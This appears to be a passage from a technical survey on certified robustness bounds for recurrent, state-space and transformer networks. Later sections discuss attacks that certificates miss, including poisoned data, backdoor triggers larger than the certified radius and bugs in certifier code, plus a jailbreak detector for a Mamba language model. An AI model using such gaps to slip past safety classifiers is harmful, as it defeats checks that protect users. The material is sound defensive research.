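A certificate for all inputs has to allow for the steepest part of every activation function, even if the network never operates there. If we know limits on the inputs, we can compute tighter slope limits for each neuron. Hamelbeck and Schiffer do this for inputs between −1 and 1:

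1. Let every entry of the initial state range from −1 to 1.
2. Compute the smallest and largest possible input to each neuron.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of tanh on that interval and use them in the neuron's constraint.
4. Apply tanh to the ends of the interval, which gives the range of the next state, and continue with the next time step.

A neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2 has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42, but if the interval contains zero, the upper limit remains 1. That is probably why the bounds for the tank networks fell by only 1.1% on average. The most sensitive inputs already lay in the permitted range, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer considered the improvement too small to justify giving up a global guarantee.

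The improvement can be much larger when neurons saturate. The neuron $x_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5x_t + u_t)$ with $y_t = x_t$ has an incremental gain of 2 over all inputs. If $u$ always lies between 2 and 3 and the state starts between −1 and 1, the argument of tanh is at least 1.5, where the slope is at most 0.18. The incremental gain is then at most $0.18/(1 - 0.09) \approx 0.20$, a tenth of the global value.

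A local bound on differences applies only if both runs stay in the region, so the perturbed input must also stay within the limits. The states must stay in the region too. In an ordinary tanh network they do so automatically, because every state after the first lies between −1 and 1. ReLU has no upper limit, so the proof also needs an invariant set, a set of states that no run leaves under the permitted inputs.

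*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2021) uses a linear matrix inequality to certify incremental quadratic constraints for a whole feedforward network over a chosen region. These constraints relate differences in the network's inputs to differences in its outputs, and they include local Lipschitz bounds. For recurrent networks, *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives matrix inequalities for both global and regional stability. Stability of an equilibrium concerns whether the state returns to it, so it does not by itself bound the difference between two arbitrary runs.

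A 2023 method by Guo, Li and Farjudian bounds the Lipschitz constant of recurrent networks by enclosing generalised gradients with interval arithmetic. Hamelbeck and Schiffer consider it especially valuable for low-dimensional data and short sequences. The method assumes a fixed initial state, so its bound covers changes in the input but not errors in the initial state.

### In what sense are the 2026 contraction conditions sharp?

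*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) collects eight matrix inequalities for checking whether the effect of a trained network's initial state fades over time. They cover discrete and continuous time, activation slopes in $[0, 1]$ or $[-1, 1]$, and networks that apply the weights before or after the activation function. Each inequality gives a rate at which two runs under the same input converge, but not a gain $\gamma$.

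For an ordinary network in discrete time with slopes in $[0, 1]$, the inequality is the contraction condition from the fixed-weight proof with $\rho^2P$ in place of $P$ in the first diagonal block, where $\rho < 1$ is now the factor by which the weighted distance between the runs shrinks at each step. To find the fastest rate the inequality can prove for a trained network, one can bisect on $\rho$, solving the inequality at each value.

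The differences between the eight cases are already visible with one neuron. In continuous time, the neuron

$$\dot x = -x + \tanh(-5x + u)$$

contracts, because its feedback always opposes a difference. The inequality for slopes in $[0, 1]$ accepts every recurrent weight below 1, including −5. The inequality for slopes in $[-1, 1]$ accepts only weights between −1 and 1. In discrete time both inequalities reject −5, correctly, because $x_{t+1} = \tanh(-5x_t)$ moves away from zero and keeps switching sign. Gokhale and colleagues prove for any number of neurons that a weight matrix satisfying a discrete-time condition also satisfies the corresponding continuous-time one.

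For one neuron, these conditions are exact for their class of activation functions. With more neurons, "sharp" has a narrower meaning. Gokhale and colleagues show that the discrete-time conditions for slopes in $[-1, 1]$ hold exactly when some diagonal $Q \succ 0$ satisfies $W^\top QW \prec Q$. They also recover the best known results for symmetric weight matrices and parameterise all the weight matrices that satisfy their conditions. Under the main theorem, a solution proves contraction, but a network without a solution may still contract.

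### LSTMs and other gated networks

Gated networks multiply signals by each other, and the quadratic constraints for activation functions do not cover these products. In an LSTM, the forget gate $f$ multiplies the stored cell state $c$. For two runs, with the second marked by a tilde,

$$fc - \tilde f\tilde c = f\,\Delta c + \tilde c\,\Delta f.$$

The effect of a change in the gate therefore depends on the size of the cell state, which the difference equations do not contain.

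This also explains why Miller and Hardt's stability condition for LSTMs is so strict. If the forget gate can reach 0.9 and each step adds at most 1 to the cell state, the cell state can reach 10. The gate multiplies the cell state, so a change in the gate can change the next cell state by up to ten times as much. An existing difference between two cell states may also keep 90% of its size at each step, which leaves a margin of only 0.1 before differences can grow. The gate may therefore change by at most a hundredth of the change in the network's state, which is why the condition limits the rows of the gate's recurrent weight matrix to 0.01.

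Hamelbeck and Schiffer cite stability conditions for trained or trainable LSTMs and gated recurrent units. Some ensure input-to-state stability, which limits the size of the state, and others ensure incremental input-to-state stability, which limits the difference between the states of two runs. Hamelbeck and Schiffer say that such methods guarantee a finite Lipschitz constant for sequences of any length, but only the incremental conditions can do that. RNN-SDP does not cover these networks, because its update equation has no gates.

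One could extend the existing proof by treating $f$ and $\tilde c$ in the difference equation as unknown factors within fixed limits, much as it already treats the slopes of the neurons. With $f$ between 0 and 0.9 and $\tilde c$ between −10 and 10, the extended proof would bound the difference between two runs. The bound would probably be loose, because it would have to hold even if both factors took their worst values at every step, whereas a real cell state reaches 10 only after the gate has stayed open for a long time.

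## What does a certified bound guarantee against an attacker?

A gain bound $\gamma$ limits how far an attacker can move a model's output, but a decision changes only when the output crosses a threshold. We also need to know how far the output is from that threshold to turn $\gamma$ into a security guarantee.

### From a gain to a certified radius

Suppose a recurrent model reads a sequence and its last output contains one score per class. The model picks the class with the highest score, say class $i$, whose lead over the runner-up is the margin $m$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input sequence, which changes the last output by $\Delta y$. The lead of $i$ over any other class $j$ then changes by

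$$|\Delta y_i - \Delta y_j| \le \sqrt2\,|\Delta y| \le \sqrt2\,\gamma\,\|\delta\|.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which one score falls as much as the other rises. The top class cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\gamma}.$$

With $m = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, this certified radius is about 0.35. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the same formula for classifiers in general. They point out that it takes little computation, because once $\gamma$ is known, a single run of the model yields the margin and therefore the radius. A regression model, like those in the F-16 perturbation test, has no classes, so an acceptable output error $\tau$ replaces the margin, and the radius is $\tau/\gamma$.

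The formula assumes that both runs start from the same state. If the attacker can also disturb the initial state, the condition becomes $\|\delta\|^2 < (m^2/2 - d(a,b))/\gamma^2$. In the example, an initial error with $d(a,b) = 0.3$ reduces the radius to 0.22, and one with $d(a,b) = 0.5$ reduces it to zero.

The radius may be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest change of class, even if $\gamma$ is exact, because the decision uses only the last output. For $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$, replacing the gain of 10 with the bound of 2.29 for a single output makes the radius over four times as large. The factor $\sqrt2$ can also make the radius smaller than necessary. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) bounds each score difference separately and takes the smallest ratio of lead to bound.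 This helps when all scores rise and fall together. In a recurrent model, we can do the same by replacing the output weights in the matrix inequality with the difference between two of their rows.

A small $\gamma$ does not make a classifier robust by itself. Dividing all output weights by 100 divides $\gamma$ by 100, but also the margin, and the radius stays the same. Margin-based training therefore rewards large margins relative to the gain. One loss that Brau and colleagues describe penalises every training example whose margin is below $\sqrt2\,\gamma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired radius. Such a loss could train a certified recurrent classifier without any change to the proof. Randomised smoothing needs no gain bound at all. It runs an arbitrary classifier on many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation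 $\sigma$ and the two leading classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this is 0.32. Smoothing also works for LSTMs, whose gates the matrix inequality does not handle. In return, every decision takes many runs, the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, and it applies to the majority vote and not to the original classifier.

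### Total and per-step budgets

The radius of 0.35 limits the norm of the perturbation over the whole sequence. An attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly can change each step by at most 0.035 over 100 steps, or 0.0035 over 10,000 steps. On an endless stream, any nonzero constant perturbation eventually exceeds the radius.

This does not mean that the model becomes more fragile as it runs. Take the neuron $x_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5x_t + u_t)$ and let the attacker change every input by at most $\delta$. Since tanh does not stretch differences,

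$$|\Delta x_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|\Delta x_t| + \delta.$$

Starting from equal states, the difference is at most $\delta$ after one step, $1.5\delta$ after two and $1.75\delta$ after three, and it never exceeds $2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$ over 10,000 steps, the whole perturbation has norm 1. The gain of 2 then bounds the state's movement by 2, which is the full width of tanh's range, while the per-step bound limits it to 0.02.

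For models with several states, a small change to the matrix inequality gives a bound of this kind. Instead of balancing stored differences against the output, we require

$$V_{t+1} \le \kappa V_t + c\,|\Delta u_t|^2, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

If no input changes by more than $\delta$, then $V$ never exceeds $c\,\delta^2/(1-\kappa)$. For fixed weights and $\kappa$, adding the neurons' quadratic constraints turns the requirement on $V$ into an LMI in the storage matrix, the multipliers and $c$. In the one-neuron example, $V = (\Delta x)^2$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $c = 2$ give $(\Delta x)^2 \le 4\delta^2$, so $|\Delta x| \le 2\delta$, the same bound as before.

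If the classifier averages its scores over all $T$ steps, the ordinary gain bound also gives an allowance per step that doesn't depend on sequence length. The average changes by at most $\gamma\|\delta\|/\sqrt T$, so the total radius grows with $\sqrt T$ and the allowance per step stays at $m/(\sqrt2\,\gamma)$. However, averaging reduces the margin $m$ if the evidence for a class appears only briefly.

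A total budget is a good model of an attacker with limited time or access, such as one who can inject a short pulse or alter a few readings. A radius of 0.35 covers one change of 0.3, or twelve changes of 0.1. A per-step budget is a better model of disturbances that never stop, such as those from a badly calibrated sensor or an attacker who keeps every reading just within an alarm's tolerance. Neither budget covers an attacker who can replace even one reading with an arbitrary value.

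Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applies a per-step budget to text. A linear model $x_t = Ax_{t-1} + Bu_t$ reads the embeddings of a comment's tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them) and classifies the comment as toxic or harmless. If every coordinate of every embedding can move by $\delta$, each coordinate of the state moves by at most

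$$\frac{\delta\,\|B\|_\infty}{1 - \|A\|_\infty},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in a row. With $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$ this is $2\delta$ once more. A training penalty on $\|A\|_\infty > 1$ raised the share of certified examples from 41% to 59%.

Like the test $\|W\| < 1$, the condition $\|A\|_\infty < 1$ is sufficient but not necessary, although Thapliyal calls it the exact threshold for certification. The matrix with rows $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$ fails it, yet with $B = I$ no coordinate of the state moves by more than $3\delta$. The certification method is also inexact, because it tracks a separate range for each coordinate and loses the connections between them. For the matrix with rows $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(-0.7, -0.7)$, the computed ranges grow by a factor of 1.4 per step, although the state never moves by more than $2.4\delta$. Some of the uncertified comments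 may therefore be safe. For a linear model, one can compute the exact range by adding up the absolute weights with which all past inputs enter the score.

### Attacks that the bound does not cover

A perturbation outside the radius may or may not change the decision. Many harmless-looking changes fall outside it because the norm measures differences step by step, regardless of meaning. Suppose the input is a 100-step sine wave of amplitude 1 with ten steps per cycle. Delaying it by one step produces a change with a norm of about 4.4, more than twelve times the radius of 0.35, though an engineer would still consider it the same vibration. The same is true of playing a recording slightly faster or rewording a sentence.

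A small change in the input can also be one that the classifier should detect. If a failing bearing changes a vibration signal by a norm of 0.2, a classifier with a certified radius of 0.35 at the healthy signal will miss the fault. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and that a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. A model that always gives the same answer has $\gamma = 0$ and an unlimited radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly with at least a given radius.

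Poisoned training data does not invalidate the proof, which depends only on the trained weights. But the model can learn wrong answers from that data, and the certificate then guarantees that perturbations within the certified radius won't change them. An attacker may also plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a chosen answer. A trigger with norm 0.1 cannot change the model's answer on an input whose certified radius is 0.35. However, the attacker chooses the trigger's size, and the certificate offers no protection against a trigger larger than the radius.

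With text, an attacker cannot make small changes to the embeddings, because replacing a token moves its embedding to another token's embedding. If the closest two embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, a radius of 0.35 rules out no attack that anyone could type. Inserting a word shifts every later token by one position, which changes most of the sequence. Brau and colleagues point to work by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that instead measures distance by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The resulting radius is a number of edits, which is much closer to what an attacker can do.

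An attacker can also exploit errors in the program that computes the certificate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found such errors in the reference implementation of GloRo, a method for training certified image classifiers. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than this figure allows. A common cause of such errors is the power method, which approaches a matrix's norm from below. If it stops early, the Lipschitz bound is too small and the certified radius is too large.

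### Combining the bound with other components

The certificate applies from the model's input onwards, so it does not cover errors in sensors or preprocessing. However, if preprocessing amplifies differences by at most $g$ and the model by at most $\gamma$, the two together amplify them by at most $g\gamma$. Per-step bounds multiply in the same way.

Whether the result is useful depends on the size of the bound. Suppose a pressure sensor is accurate to 0.02 bar at every step, and preprocessing divides its readings by a fixed standard deviation of 0.5 bar. The model's input is then accurate to 0.04, and the state of the one-neuron model to 0.08. If the state is 0.1 away from the alarm threshold, no error within the sensor's specification can change the decision. With a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, the bound on the state error would be 0.8, which is nearly useless because the state only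 ranges from −1 to 1.

The combined bound quickly becomes less accurate as a chain gets longer. Five components with a gain of 3 each have a combined bound of 243, which leaves a certified radius of 0.003 for a margin of 1. The true gain may be much smaller, as with the product of single-step bounds. One remedy for linear filters is to add the filter's state to the model's and certify both with one matrix inequality.

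Some common components have no finite gain. A filter that treats readings above 5 as errors and replaces them with zero turns a change from 4.99 to 5.01 into a change of about 5. Clipping the readings at 5 instead has a gain of 1. Normalising each sequence by its own standard deviation is also risky, because the amplification grows without limit as the signal becomes nearly constant.

In a feedback loop, the plant's incremental gain $g$ and the controller's incremental gain $\gamma$ must satisfy $\gamma g < 1$ for the guarantee to hold. The loop then amplifies a change in the disturbance at the plant's input by at most $g/(1 - \gamma g)$. For $g = 4$, this bound is 6.7 with $\gamma = 0.1$, 20 with $\gamma = 0.2$ and 100 with $\gamma = 0.24$. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) cites such loops as a reason to fix the controller's gain before training, since every controller that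 training can produce then keeps the loop stable. The guarantee also requires a bound on the plant's gain, which for a physical machine usually comes from measurements rather than a proof.

Composition does nothing about poisoned data, changes of meaning or wrong answers. They have no gain that one could multiply.

### How far does the method reach towards large sequence models?

Many recent sequence models consist of state-space layers, each a linear recurrent system followed by a memoryless nonlinear function. These models are easier to certify because a matrix inequality gives the exact gain of a linear system. In L2RU, layer $i$ also adds its input to its output, so if the linear part has gain $\gamma_i$ and the nonlinear function has Lipschitz bound $\zeta_i$, the layer's gain is at most $1 + \gamma_i\zeta_i$. L2RU rescales the last weight matrix so that the product over all layers equals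 the prescribed bound. Massai and colleagues define the gain relative to zero input, but the same product bounds how much the outputs of two runs can differ relative to the difference in their inputs, since every part of the model is linear or Lipschitz.

The bound grows quickly with depth. When $\gamma_i\zeta_i = 1$, each layer doubles it, so three layers multiply it by 8 and 48 layers by nearly $3 \times 10^{14}$. Keeping the factor below 3 with 48 layers requires each $\gamma_i\zeta_i$ to be about 1/48, so each layer can change its input only slightly.

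Massai and colleagues offer two versions of the linear part. One can represent almost every square system within the bound but must run step by step. The other can process long sequences in parallel but leaves out some admissible systems. On a benchmark with two water tanks, the sequential version had a test error of 0.316 and took 83 seconds to train, against 0.430 and 13 seconds for the parallel one. Both models had fewer than 1,400 parameters. Because training could adjust $\gamma$, the benchmark does not show how a strict bound affects performance. A follow-up, *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026), generalises the construction but still relies on conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. Barbara and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested such gain-bounded models at scale. Their R2DN experiments did not prescribe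 a gain.

Mamba, a state-space architecture for language and other long sequences, is harder to certify because its memory depends on the input. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, study a single number in its state, which follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda\tau_t}.$$

The model computes both the target $c_t$ and the timescale $\tau_t > 0$ from the input, and $\lambda > 0$ is a fixed decay rate. A perturbation therefore changes how much the model remembers as well as what it adds. If one bounds the change in $\tau_t$ by a fixed amount, the bound on the state can grow with the length of the sequence. Humphries and Midgley bound the ratio of the two timescales instead. If they differ by at most a factor $e^\rho$, then $a_t$ changes by at most $(e^\rho - 1)(1 - a_t)$. A step that adds little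 new information can then add only a little error, and the difference between two runs from the same state obeys

$$|\Delta h_t| \le a_t\,|\Delta h_{t-1}| + (1 - a_t)E, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1),$$

where $\eta$ bounds the change in the targets and $M$ their size. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the previous difference and $E$, so the difference never exceeds $E$, at any length. With $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.1$ the bound is 0.21, and Humphries and Midgley construct inputs that come arbitrarily close to 0.10.

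The bound for one cell is therefore within about a factor of two of the best possible, but the bounds for a whole block of the network are much looser. On two small models trained on one day of stock-exchange orders, the block bounds were more than five orders of magnitude above the changes that gradient attacks found. Better attacks might narrow the gap, but probably not by that much. The block bounds also start from the normalised input, so they leave out the sensitivity of the normalisation. For complete Mamba networks, *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) only sketches a way to derive bounds that hold in a limited region.

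A matrix inequality can also serve as a training penalty for such models, but the penalty gives no guarantee. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025), such a penalty reduced the average violation of the inequality under perturbed inputs from 0.023 to 0.005, but did not change the forecasting error on these inputs.

Thapliyal attached a small state-space detector to the token embeddings of a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules. The proof for the linear classifier does not extend to this detector. A logistic regression on the averaged embeddings detected jailbreaks at least as well, and it is easy to certify because moving each coordinate of the average by at most $\delta$ changes the score by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights.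 Thapliyal's claim that only the state-space detector can be certified is therefore wrong.

The attention layers in transformers, which most large language models use, have no finite Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. These layers replace each token by a weighted average of all tokens, with weights that depend on products of tokens. For example, let three tokens be the numbers $x$, $R$ and $-R$, and set all weight matrices to 1. Near $x = 0$, the output for the first token changes $(1 + 2R^2)/3$ times as fast as $x$, which is 67 times for $R = 10$ and 6,667 times for $R = 100$. This factor grows without limit as $R$ increases. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calls this a minor limitation in practice, because a finite vocabulary keeps the inputs within a bounded set. The bound is then finite but not small. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity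 in neural networks* (2026), it grows with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

Changing the attention layer helps. One variant computes the weights from distances between tokens instead of products, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that its bound does not depend on the magnitude of the inputs, though it still depends on the sequence length. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves a bound of 1 for a rescaled form of attention if its inputs have unit norm. Brau and colleagues nevertheless know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. They also describe LipNeXt, an image architecture without attention that keeps every layer's Lipschitz bound at 1 and is intended for billion-parameter models, so the number of parameters is not the only obstacle.
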